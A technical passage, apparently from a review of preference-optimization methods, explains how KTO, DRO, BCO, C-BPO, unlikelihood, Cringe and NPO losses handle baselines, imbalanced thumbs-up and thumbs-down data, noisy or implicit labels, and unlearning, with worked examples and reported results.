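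A bad baseline does more damage here than in KTO. If V were 0.95 on the hard prompt too, the target probability for its good answer would be 0.11 instead of 0.45. If V were above 1, the loss would initially make good answers less likely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the wrong baseline only adds noise, because the policy itself produces the answers and the errors average out. With recorded answers from another source, the errors don't average out, so training produces the wrong policy.

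Richemond and colleagues show that the resulting error in an answer's log-probability is at most 2/β times the error in V, times the largest relative gap between the policy's probability for an answer and the data source's. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.05 in V and a gap of 100%, the bound is 1 nat, so a probability could be wrong by a factor of 2.7. With β = 1 and the same error and gap, it could be wrong by only about 11%.

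They tested DRO on UltraFeedback with two T5 models, an older design from Google, and used PaLM 2 as the judge.

| Model | DRO against SFT model | KTO against SFT model | DRO against KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, 770 million parameters | 78.9% | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| T5-XL, 3 billion parameters | 81.5% | 78.2% | 57.5% |

The comparison gives DRO an advantage because it was trained on the full UltraFeedback scores, while KTO was trained on binary labels. Richemond and colleagues labelled each answer by checking whether its score was above the batch average, which discards finer differences and can make the same answer good in one batch and bad in another. They tried three values of β for KTO, and the largest, 5.0, worked best, so a still larger value might have done better. A fair test for thumbs-up data would give both methods the same binary labels. Richemond and colleagues describe the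 study as limited in scale and in the number of tasks.

The DRO ablation is better evidence on the baseline because it compares only versions of DRO. In shorter runs on the smaller model, DRO won 76.6% of comparisons with the SFT model when V could differ within a batch, and 72.1% when the whole batch shared one value. The version with separate values won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the shared version, so a shared baseline kept most of the benefit.

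The separate values require training a second network. When Richemond and colleagues had the policy network produce V as well, the win rate dropped to 55.5%. They also tried eliminating V by substituting its best value into the loss, which turns the loss into the variance of R − β · r across several answers to one prompt. Since the data has only one rated answer per prompt, they took the variance across the different prompts in a batch instead, which amounts to using the batch mean as the baseline. This version beat the SFT model but did worse than DRO with a learned V.

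## Unequal numbers of good and bad examples

Besides shifting some baselines, an uneven mix of labels changes how hard each class pulls on the policy. Suppose a log has 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. At the first training step every answer is at the baseline, so with both λ weights at 1, KTO counts each example equally. Write g_D for the average direction that makes a desirable answer likelier, and g_U for the same average over undesirable answers. Summed over the log, the update is proportional to:

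1,000 · g_D − 10,000 · g_U = 1,000 · (g_D − g_U) − 9,000 · g_U

The first term on the right teaches the policy what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The second makes everything typical of bad answers less likely, including what they share with good ones, such as fluent English or the usual layout of a reply. Setting λ_D to 10 removes the second term:

10 · 1,000 · g_D − 10,000 · g_U = 10,000 · (g_D − g_U)

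With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, weighted by λ_D and λ_U, the two classes contribute equally to training when λ_D · n_D = λ_U · n_U. This balance is exact only at the start of training, because each example's effect on the gradient later also depends on its distance from the baseline. Optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel the overall size of the gradient, so the ratio of the two weights matters more than their absolute values.

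Increasing the weight on desirable examples doesn't fully make up for having few of them. A batch of 32 from this log has about three desirable examples on average, and about 5% of batches have none. With λ_D at 10, an accidental thumbs-up also gets ten times the weight of an accidental thumbs-down.

### KTO's weighting rule

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that:

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

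With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, this gives a λ_D between 10 and 15 if λ_U is 1. With the opposite ratio, it gives a λ_U between 6.7 and 10 if λ_D is 1. At the upper limit, the first update on the example log is 10,000 · (g_D − g_U) + 5,000 · g_D, which is the balanced update plus some ordinary imitation of the good answers.

The range comes from experiments in which the best value depended on the data. A ratio of 4:3 in favor of desirable examples worked best on imbalanced samples from a mix of public preference datasets (SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant), whichever class was in the minority. On UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best.

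The runs on balanced UltraFeedback data also suggest treating the range as a starting point for a search. Raising λ_D from the default of 1 to 1.33, which is within the range, lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 45.4. Lowering λ_D to 0.75, which is outside the range, reduced that score by only 2 points. Both changes gave a GSM8K score of 52.0, slightly below the default's 53.5. The HumanEval programming score rose from 30.9 with the default to 32.8 with λ_D at 1.33.

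For tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1. If a log has ten times as many bad answers as good ones, λ_D would then be below 10, but it could still be well above λ_U.

### Discarding 90% of the good answers

Most of the KTO paper's experiments use split pairs, so KTO might have benefited from seeing a good and a bad answer to every prompt. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded a growing share of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B, and kept all the undesirable ones. With 90% of the desirable examples gone, the ratio was 1:10 and most bad answers had no good counterpart. They set λ_U to 1 and λ_D to 13.33, which again gives a 4:3 ratio when each weight is multiplied by its number of examples. KTO still outperformed DPO, although it trained on only 55% of the answers in the full dataset.

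DPO was easy to match here, because preference training added almost nothing to SFT at this model size. SFT also took its targets from the preferred answers, so a model that went through SFT first could have learned from some of the discarded answers anyway.

The experiment supports the claim that KTO can work without most of the pairs. It is weaker evidence about how KTO would perform on logs in which good answers are rare, because the discarded examples came from a balanced dataset and were chosen at random. The remaining tenth was therefore a fair sample of the good answers, and giving each one a weight of 10 would have restored the original balance on average.

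### Missing good labels and rare good answers

Suppose users approve of half of a chatbot's very short answers, but a faulty logging system loses 90% of the thumbs-ups. Out of 100 short answers, 5 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs remain. Setting λ_D to 10 makes the 5 thumbs-ups count as 50, which restores the original even split.

Suppose instead that the log is complete, and that 55 users rated short answers but only 5 liked them. The counts and the effect of the weight are the same as before, but here the weight turns a clear majority against short answers into a tie. If 6 of the 55 had approved, the weighted totals would be 60 against 49, and KTO would make short answers more likely even though 89% of users disliked them. A developer can't determine which case applies from the labels alone, without knowing how the log was collected.

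KTO's rule has a simple interpretation in the second case. As the calculation for mixed labels showed, KTO raises an answer when its approval share exceeds λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). If the weights exactly balance the two totals, this threshold equals:

n_D / (n_D + n_U)

This threshold is the average approval rate of the whole log, so KTO raises the probability of answers with above-average approval instead of those that a majority likes. For a log with one good example for every ten bad ones, the threshold falls from 50% to 9.1%, or to 6.3% at the upper limit of the recommended range.

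A lower threshold can be useful. If a model answers badly most of the time, equal weights may push down every kind of answer in the log, including the least bad, and leave it unclear where the probability should go. "Better than average" at least gives the policy something to move toward. But the average covers all prompts, so on an easy prompt where most answers get 60% approval, an answer with 30% would still count as good. (A different mix of prompts behind each label causes further trouble.)

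Developers who know that their log is complete could instead set the ratio from the lowest approval rate they are willing to accept, t. The formula then gives λ_D / λ_U = (1 − t) / t. A minimum of 30% gives a ratio of 2.3, far below the 10 to 15 that KTO's rule recommends for a log with 10 bad examples for every good one. This method follows from the loss, but the KTO paper doesn't test it on a log where most answers really are bad.

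The threshold matters only when similar answers get different labels. If a program checks every answer and the policy distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, each answer has an approval share of 0 or 1, and the weights affect how fast the policy moves but not its direction. The cross-entropy loss is also less sensitive to the weights. With mixed labels, a λ_D of 10 raises every answer's target by the same amount, log 10 (about 2.3), which preserves the differences between answers.

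Methods that score answers relative to each other face a more direct version of the problem. *wd1* (2025) trains diffusion language models on reasoning tasks with one set of weights that raises the probability of sampled answers and another that lowers it. If all the samples are bad and the raising weights have the larger total, training makes bad answers more likely. It can also make good answers less likely, if all the samples are good and the lowering weights have the larger total. The paper therefore gives the two sets equal totals. When its labels are correct, KTO avoids raising the probability of bad answers in this way, because a batch of bad answers contains no examples labeled desirable.

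### Which class is more costly to lose

In tests of ELBO-KTO, Jindal and colleagues removed examples from one class of kto-mix-14k at a time. They kept λ_D · n_D equal to λ_U · n_U and again compared the trained models with LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Removing examples from either class lowered the win rate, but removing desirable ones lowered it much more. They connect this with the KTO paper's finding that desirable examples should get somewhat more weight.

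The asymmetry may also come from the dataset. Its desirable test answers beat LLaDA-8B-Instruct's in 70.1% of comparisons, and its undesirable ones won 47.3%. If the training answers are similar, the desirable ones are much better than the model's usual output, while the undesirable ones are about as good. The asymmetry might be smaller on UltraFeedback, where the figures are 61.6% and 40.0%, but Jindal and colleagues ran the imbalance test only on kto-mix-14k.

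ELBO-KTO's batch-mean baseline may also contribute. In a batch with one good answer at 20 nats and seven bad ones at −20, the baseline is −15. With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 7, the good answer then has a total weight of 0.20 and the bad ones 1.64, so the baseline cancels most of λ_D's correction for the imbalance. A baseline of zero would give each class a total weight of 0.73. When bad answers are scarce, the baseline reduces their weight instead, but training then mostly imitates good answers, which probably does less harm.

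Ma and colleagues found a related problem when they adapted BCO to imitate one user's writing. They describe BCO's δ as drifting toward the larger class. BCO's formula should prevent that, but the average for a class with only one or two examples in a batch is still noisy. To correct the drift, they keep a separate moving average of the rewards in each class and set δ halfway between the two.

They tested it with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 texts by other users for every text by the target user. Without the separate averages, performance dropped when the ratio moved away from 1:1. At 1.5, when little of the user's own writing was available, the model did worse than one trained on that writing with plain SFT. With the separate averages, the ratio mattered much less, and 1.5 beat 1:1 once there was enough of the user's writing. The baseline is the likely cause of the drop without separate averages, because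 their loss averages each class before adding the two, so class size doesn't change the totals.

Developers can also balance a dataset by discarding examples from the larger class, but this wastes data. *RLBFF* (2025) tested this approach on reward models trained with yes-or-no labels for separate principles. Equalizing the labels within each principle left about 16,000 examples, slightly under half the data, so the rarer label must have made up less than a quarter of the original set. The score on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, fell from 83.6 to 81.5, while the score on a second test, JudgeBench, stayed at 76.3. Training on the unbalanced data therefore did no visible harm, but the result may not carry over to KTO, which trains a policy rather than a reward model.

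### Varying the weights on naturally imbalanced data

In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked with data that was naturally imbalanced, rather than made so by discarding examples at random. They had Qwen3-8B answer factual questions with and without written reasoning. They labelled a reasoning trace desirable if the model was right with reasoning and wrong without it, and undesirable if the reverse was true. After filtering for consistency and length, they had 4,830 desirable traces and 2,143 undesirable ones.

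Their loss differs from KTO only in weighting each token's log-ratio according to whether the step from one kind of reasoning to the next, such as from retrieval to self-verification, is typical of good or bad traces. They kept λ_D at 1 and varied λ_U. The table shows accuracy on the question sets NQ-Open and SciQ.

| λ_U | (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) | NQ-Open | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 34.10 | 67.10 |
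| 1.0 | 2.25 | 36.26 | 69.60 |
| 1.2 | 1.88 | 36.51 | 70.40 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 37.34 | 70.70 |
| 2.0 | 1.13 | 31.69 | 67.40 |
| 2.2 | 1.02 | 32.02 | 68.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.90 | 32.08 | 67.10 |

The best setting is at the upper limit of KTO's range. Two settings well inside the range left the model worse on NQ-Open than before training, whereas training without any correction for the imbalance gave a score only about a point below the best setting. NQ-Open has 3,610 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the drop between 1.5 and 2.0 is too large for the choice of questions to explain. The drop could still depend on the particular training runs, since accuracy falls abruptly and then barely changes.

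Wang and colleagues note that ordinary KTO usually declines more gently, and they attribute the steep drop to bad examples having a stronger suppressing effect in their setting. They varied the weights only for their own loss, so the table gives reason for caution about heavy weights on undesirable examples but doesn't directly measure KTO.

*From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) provides little evidence about λ, though it tests the effect of rebalancing training data. It compares DPO, KTO and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, a loss on pairs that needs no reference model), each with and without rebalancing, on sorting interview transcripts into four classes based on signs of anxiety and depression. Rebalancing raised the best macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts all classes equally, from 0.318 to 0.380 for ORPO and from 0.247 to 0.349 for DPO. KTO scored 0.120 with and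 without rebalancing.

Arcan interprets this as a limitation of the method itself. However, KTO's average recall was exactly 0.25, which is what a model gets by giving every transcript the same label when there are four classes. Its precision and F1 also fit a model that always gives one label, which is correct for about 32% of the transcripts. Training had evidently failed before balance could matter. The rebalancing also concerned the mix of diagnostic classes, which is different from the imbalance between good and bad examples that λ_D and λ_U correct. DPO and ORPO have no such imbalance because every pair contains one preferred and one rejected answer, and the paper reports neither weight for KTO.

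## Different prompts behind the labels, and labels that are wrong

A log with equal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs can still mislead if the two kinds of label come from different prompts. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's version of BCO, gives the example of a model that is good at writing and poor at coding. Most of its thumbs-ups come from writing prompts, and most of its thumbs-downs from coding prompts. Suppose the log looks like this:

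| Label | Writing prompts | Coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 900 | 100 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 900 |

A classifier that sees only the topic gets 1,800 of these 2,000 labels right. BCO's classifier score comes from the policy's own probabilities, so the policy can fit the labels the same way, by raising the log-ratio of every writing answer in the log, good or bad, and lowering that of every coding answer. Since the probabilities of all answers to a prompt sum to one, the probability taken from the rated coding answers goes to coding answers that nobody has rated, which may be worse. DPO avoids this because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

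### Reweighting the thumbs-downs

Jung and colleagues proposed a correction in the first version of the BCO paper, from April 2024, and TRL still offers it under the name "underlying distribution matching". It has four steps:

1. Convert each prompt into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers.
2. Train a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether the prompt's answer got a thumbs-up. Call its predicted probability c(x).
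3. Compute the weight c(x) / (1 − c(x)) for each prompt with a thumbs-down.
4. Multiply the loss on each undesirable answer by its prompt's weight. Desirable answers keep a weight of 1.

The aim is to make the thumbs-downs look as if they came from the same prompts as the thumbs-ups. That requires weighting each one by the density ratio p_up(x) / p_down(x), which is how common such prompts are among the thumbs-ups, divided by how common they are among the thumbs-downs. By Bayes' rule, the classifier's odds contain this ratio:

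c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = (n_up / n_down) · p_up(x) / p_down(x)

In the example, n_up and n_down are equal, so the odds equal the density ratio. The classifier gives writing prompts a 0.9 probability of having a thumbs-up and coding prompts 0.1, so the weights are 9 and 0.11. The 100 writing thumbs-downs then count as 900 and the 900 coding thumbs-downs as 100, which matches the thumbs-ups, so topic alone predicts only half of the weighted labels.

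If 90% of the labels are thumbs-ups, n_up / n_down is 9, and every weight is nine times too large. Even if both labels came from the same prompts, the classifier would output 0.9 everywhere and each thumbs-down would get a weight of 9 instead of 1. Developers can avoid this by multiplying the odds by n_down / n_up, or by training the classifier on equal numbers of prompts from each class.

The harm from the extra factor depends on how the software averages the loss. BCO's formula averages each class separately and adds the two results, so a factor of 9 makes the undesirable class dominate. If the software averages over all examples together, the factor happens to cancel the nine-to-one imbalance, and adding a correction for class size would then correct for the imbalance twice.

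The method also needs both labels to occur on every kind of prompt. If no coding answer ever got a thumbs-up, the density ratio for coding prompts would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the coding thumbs-downs. The classifier must not memorize individual prompts, because when each prompt has only one label, a classifier that memorizes every prompt gives every thumbs-down a weight near zero.

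Large weights make training noisier. In the example, the 1,000 weighted thumbs-downs carry about as much statistical information as 123 equally weighted ones, because most of the weight is on 100 examples. Hugging Face limits the weights to between 0.5 and 10 by default, and trains the classifier on a sample of 1,024 prompts. The lower limit raises the coding weight from 0.11 to 0.5, so the coding thumbs-downs count as 450 examples instead of 100. This makes the correction incomplete, but topic alone predicts only 57% of the weighted labels, down from 90%.

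Making the thumbs-downs match the thumbs-ups concentrates training on writing, where the model is already good, so a developer may instead weight the thumbs-ups by the inverse ratio. The 100 good coding answers would then count as 900. This suits a product whose users mostly ask for code, but an accidental thumbs-up on a coding answer would also count nine times.

Jung and colleagues left the correction out of the 2025 version of their paper. Its experiments with absolute labels hardly test the problem of mismatched prompts, because every answer with a thumbs-up comes with a thumbs-down answer to the same prompt, unlike in most chatbot logs. The experiments use HelpSteer2, with two scored answers to each of 7,221 prompts. Only the top helpfulness score counts as a thumbs-up, and Jung and colleagues removed pairs with equal scores, so a prompt can have at most one thumbs-up. Since 38.65% of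 the labels are thumbs-ups, about 5,580 prompts have one label of each kind and the other 1,640 have two thumbs-downs.

### When "bad" means "not known to be good"

Reweighting prompts doesn't help if the labels are unreliable. C-BPO, Ma and colleagues' adaptation of BCO to one user's writing, labels other people's texts as bad. Many of these texts are good by the user's standards too, because they are fluent, on topic and in the right format. C-BPO's positive-unlabeled correction therefore treats other people's texts as a mixture of good and bad.

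Let α be the share of the other users' texts that would suit the target user. If we label all of them bad, the average loss U is:

U = α · P + (1 − α) · N

P is the average loss on the suitable texts and N the average loss on the unsuitable ones. Only N belongs in training, because P penalizes the policy for writing as the user would like. Nobody knows which texts are suitable, but the user's own texts can stand in for them. Labelling those texts bad and averaging the loss gives an estimate of P. The rest is algebra:

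N = (U − α · P) / (1 − α)

With U = 0.80, P = 1.20 and α = 0.3, N is 0.63. C-BPO adds N to the usual loss for labelling the user's own texts as good.

N is an average of positive losses, so its true value can't be negative, but its estimate can. Suppose the policy's scores give the user's own texts a 90% probability of being good and the other texts 20%. Then P is 2.30, U is 0.22, and the estimate of N is −0.67. The policy could keep lowering the loss by memorizing the user's texts, because P is subtracted in the estimate and has no upper limit. C-BPO replaces negative estimates with zero. A constant has no gradient, so the update then only trains the policy to imitate the user's own texts and no longer lowers the scores of the others.

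This clamp can take effect early. If α = 0.3 and all texts within each set get the same score, the estimate reaches zero once the probabilities are about 70% for the user's texts and 30% for the others.

At the first training step, the correction doesn't change the direction of the update. All scores are at the baseline, so the gradient of the corrected loss is BCO's gradient multiplied by 1 / (1 − α). If we ignore the clamp, the optima of the two losses also rank texts in the same order, by how much more often the target user writes such texts than other people do. The correction only makes the scores more extreme. Its practical benefit must therefore come from what happens during training. The clamp is a plausible reason, because it limits how far the policy moves away from other people's writing.

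One measurement in the C-BPO paper fits this explanation. Ma and colleagues trained a model on a group of similar users, then personalized it for one of them. BCO significantly lowered the probability of tokens in the other users' texts, and C-BPO reduced that effect.

To choose α, Ma and colleagues train another classifier on embeddings to tell the user's texts from other people's. They then divide its average output on other people's texts by its average output on held-out texts by the user. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, α is 0.25. This gives the right share of suitable texts if they are easy to separate from unsuitable ones and resemble the user's own. But a user with an unmistakable style would get an α near zero, even if the other texts were full of good general writing. Because the user wrote none of the other texts, Ma and colleagues treat α as a measure of overlapping features,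 not as a count of mislabelled texts.

C-BPO also sets its baseline from the separate running averages described earlier, which keep it steady when one class is scarce.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct with equal numbers of texts by the user and by other people. ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between the output and what the user wrote. CoPE samples its own rejected answers and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.

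| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained on the task but not the user | 0.357 | 0.289 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.514 |
| SFT on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| CoPE | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.519 |
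| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than plain SFT on all five tasks. On headlines and paper titles, they did worse than even the model they started from, so the unreliable negatives seem to have hurt more than they helped. C-BPO had the best score on every task, though on ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account, CoPE was slightly ahead for Reddit posts, at 0.120 against 0.118.

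KTO, BCO and C-BPO all used a learning rate of 1e-6, which may not suit them equally well. C-BPO also differs from BCO in both the correction and the separate averages, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. Varying α and the choice of other users gives better evidence for the correction. When Ma and colleagues took the negatives from people whose writing was most like the target user's, KTO and BCO did significantly worse than with randomly chosen people, and C-BPO needed a higher α. With the least similar people, the best α was lower. The mixture model predicts both shifts in α.

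The method needs other users' raw texts, which Ma and colleagues list as a privacy risk and an obstacle to training on users' own devices.

### When no reaction is not a rejection

Chatbot logs also record behavior that users didn't mean as a rating, such as copying or sharing an answer. A copied answer was probably useful, but one that nobody copied may have been useful too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary positive-unlabeled learning fails here as well. It assumes that every unlabelled answer has the same chance of being good, but people often copy a good answer to a factual question and rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation.

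Their method, ImplicitRM, therefore estimates two probabilities for each answer: q, that the user liked it, and t, that the user would copy an answer of this kind if they liked it. A copy requires both. If there was no copy, the probability that the user liked the answer anyway is:

q · (1 − t) / (1 − q · t)

Suppose q is 0.7. If the user doesn't copy the answer, the probability that it is good falls to 0.32 for a factual question with t = 0.8, but only to 0.69 for casual conversation with t = 0.05. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as soft labels to train a reward model, which then scores answers during reinforcement learning. The same soft labels could also be used in a cross-entropy loss like BCO's, where each uncopied answer would count partly as good and partly as bad.

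Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. Correct estimates are hard to get because the log records only how often people copy, which is the product q · t. A copy rate of 9% fits q = 0.9 and t = 0.1 just as well as q = 0.1 and t = 0.9. Both estimators take the same input, and the training objective treats them symmetrically, so telling them apart requires information from outside the log. For example, a developer could ask a sample of users whether they liked answers they hadn't copied.

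Wang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better results after reinforcement learning. They simulated the missing feedback on three datasets with known ratings, making the chance of a reaction depend on whether the answer was actually good. Whether real users react may also depend on many other things, including the topic.

### Correcting for flipped labels

An explicit thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be wrong too, and if the error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. Write ε_D for the share of truly good answers that get a thumbs-down, and ε_U for the share of truly bad answers that get a thumbs-up. Let ℓ_good and ℓ_bad be the losses that an answer would have under each label. The corrected losses are:

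thumbs-up: [(1 − ε_U) · ℓ_good − ε_D · ℓ_bad] / (1 − ε_D − ε_U)

thumbs-down: [(1 − ε_D) · ℓ_bad − ε_U · ℓ_good] / (1 − ε_D − ε_U)

The loss, averaged over the random label errors, is then ℓ_good for a truly good answer and ℓ_bad for a truly bad one, the same as if every label were correct.

For KTO this turns out to be simple. With equal weights and a fixed baseline, ℓ_bad is 1 − ℓ_good, so apart from constants the correction only changes the ratio of KTO's weights:

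λ_D / λ_U = (1 + ε_D − ε_U) / (1 + ε_U − ε_D)

If users reject 30% of good answers and approve 10% of bad ones, the ratio is 1.2 / 0.8, or 1.5. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and KTO needs no correction, as the result from Nishimori and colleagues implies. A developer could estimate the two rates by having careful raters check a sample of the log.

With cross-entropy, the correction changes the shape of the loss. The subtracted term is unbounded, so the policy can drive the corrected loss far below zero by becoming more and more confident about answers it has seen only once. The clamp in C-BPO addresses the same problem.

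Some labels cannot be corrected. *PLC-DPO* (2026) observes that methods for noisy pairs mostly treat a label as either right or reversed, and pay less attention to pairs that contain no information about preference. For a user who gives every reply a thumbs-up, ε_D = 0 and ε_U = 1, so the formulas above divide by zero and the labels are best left out.

The formulas also assume that errors are independent and equally likely on all answers of the same quality. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, but all 500 are among the 800 labels on one topic. The overall error rate is 5%, but 62.5% of the labels on that topic are wrong, and KTO fits the majority label. This could happen if a group of users agreed to vote down all good answers about a political party.

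Ignoring examples that the policy fits badly is a risky defense against label-flip attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that, for pairs, a high loss can mean either a wrong label or a correct label on a difficult comparison. Once the policy has learned from the flipped labels, the correct labels that contradict them are the ones with high losses. KTO has the same weakness because it gives little weight to answers far on the wrong side of the baseline.

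*SeaPO* (2025) compared KTO and DPO on unreliable data. In its original data, the preferred and rejected answers could both be correct, so some answers marked as undesirable were good. Training on these data left DPO's average score slightly unstable, while KTO's improved modestly. When the rejected answers instead contained errors added on purpose, DPO gained almost 4 points and KTO did even better. This is some evidence that KTO tolerates good answers among its undesirable examples. But the experiment changed the answers rather than a known share of the labels, so it doesn't show how high a label error rate KTO can tolerate.

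## Lowering the probability of bad answers

Even a correct thumbs-down only identifies an answer to avoid. The losses below turn that label into a gradient of the form weight · ∇log π(y|x), and each training step moves the policy against this gradient to make the answer y less likely. The losses differ mainly in the weight, which determines when training stops lowering the answer's probability. None of them fully determines which other answers gain that probability, though some constrain it more than others.

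### Unlikelihood training

The oldest of these losses had a narrower purpose. Language models of the late 2010s often got stuck in loops, and Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, found that about 43% of the short word sequences in their model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their remedy adds a penalty to ordinary training for each token that should not come next:

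−log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an unwanted token. The unwanted tokens are all those in the preceding text except the correct next token. In a second stage, the model writes its own continuations, and the penalty applies to tokens in a repeated phrase.

On Wikipedia text, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 28.3% with the first stage and to 5.8% with both. The model became slightly worse at predicting the next word, with perplexity rising from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowdworkers preferred the fully trained model's text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

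The derivative of the penalty with respect to log p is p / (1 − p), which is the weight on the gradient of log p. This weight is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the penalty lowers the token's probability less strongly as the token becomes rare, which is desirable for a single token.

This weighting does not suit whole answers. If an answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole answer, and therefore its weight, is about 10⁻¹⁵. The loss then does almost nothing to make the answer less likely, although the model may write it, or something very close to it, quite often.

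Developers can instead apply the penalty to every token of a bad answer separately, but then it also falls on harmless tokens. A model computes a raw score (logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the unlikelihood loss on an unwanted token's logit equals p, the probability the model gave that token, so the loss pushes hardest on the most probable tokens. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and gave "of" a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.40, the loss pushes down the harmless "of" more than twice as hard as the incorrect "Sydney".

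### The Cringe loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, compare each bad token with one that the model might have written instead. For every token of a bad answer, the method takes the model's top few predictions, leaves out the bad token, and samples an alternative from the rest in proportion to their probabilities. The loss is:

log(1 + p_bad / p_alt)

This is the DPO loss for a pair of tokens, with β = 1 and no reference model, except that the model itself supplies the preferred token. Each update is weighted by p_bad / (p_bad + p_alt), which is 0.75 if the bad token has probability 0.6 and the alternative 0.2, and falls to 0.09 if the bad token has only 0.02. The update lowers the bad token's logit and raises the alternative's by the same amount, so this loss shifts probability from the bad token to the alternative. The model is also trained to imitate good answers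 in the ordinary way.

Adolphs and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot to avoid toxic replies and, separately, to avoid contradicting itself. The table gives the share of replies that a classifier judged acceptable.

| Training | Safe replies to toxic prompts | Replies without contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
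| Cringe, repeated on the model's own labelled replies | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The 99.9% overstates how well the method works, because the same classifier labelled the model's replies during the repeated training and graded its replies afterwards. A second, unrelated safety test also favoured the method. The margin was smaller on the third test, which used about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each reply as good or bad. This test is the closest of the three to a thumbs-down log. Cringe had a word-overlap score of 17.8 on it, compared with 17.5 for unlikelihood and 14.9 for the starting model.

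The method's weakness is that it relies on the model for the alternative. In place of "Sydney", a good model will often propose "Canberra", but a poor one may propose "Melbourne", and the loss then reinforces that wrong answer. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model good enough to offer reasonable candidates.

### Gradient ascent and its collapse

The most direct method is to reverse SFT and minimize log π(y|x) on the bad answers. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it increases the ordinary prediction loss. The weight on ∇log π is always 1.

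Because log π has no lower bound, the loss keeps falling as a bad answer's probability approaches zero. Lowering the probability from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ reduces the loss by 4.6, and so does lowering it from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²². The second reduction is useless because the model would never have written the answer anyway, but the gradient is just as strong and changes parameters that every other answer depends on.

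Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, where the aim is to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The usual test is TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on the full set and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent briefly improved forgetting, but then both forgetting and general ability fell sharply. On the 1% task, the best stopping point was the sixth update, but they found no pattern that would predict the best stopping point on another task.

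Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, used gradients to measure how much each unlearning update also worsened predictions on other data. The harm to other data was about as large as the effect on the targeted data. They attribute this harm to the factor 1/p in ∇log p = ∇p / p, which grows as a token is forgotten. Their correction to gradient ascent multiplies each token's term by p^α. With α = 1 and the multiplier treated as a constant, the weight on ∇log p is p, which is almost the same as the weight p / (1 − p) in the 2019 unlikelihood loss when p is small.

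### DPO without the preferred answer

Zhang and colleagues took another route, starting from the DPO loss. An unlearning dataset has only answers to reject, so they delete the preferred answer's implied reward from it. That amounts to comparing the bad answer with an imaginary preferred one whose probability never changes. With a scaling factor of 2/β, the result is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO):

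L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · r(x,y)) = (2/β) · log(1 + (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

Apart from the factor, this is BCO's loss for an undesirable answer with the baseline δ at zero. Differentiating with respect to the log-ratio gives the weight:

∇L_NPO = 2σ(β · r(x,y)) · ∇log π(y|x)

At the first step the log-ratio r is zero, so the weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as in gradient ascent. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has lowered r to −50. Then β · r is −5, σ(−5) is 0.0067, and the weight is about 0.013. The loss cannot fall below zero, so lowering r further would reduce it only slightly. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

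NPO compares the answer's probability with its probability under the reference model, whereas unlikelihood compares it with 1. This is why NPO works on whole answers. The table shows the weights for the earlier 50-token answer, with β = 0.1. For comparison, it includes KTO's weight for an undesirable answer, with a baseline of zero and λ_U = 1.

| Loss on the whole answer | Weight on ∇log π | r = 20 | r = 0 | r = −50 |
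|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | π / (1 − π) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| NPO | 2σ(βr) | 1.76 | 1 | 0.013 |
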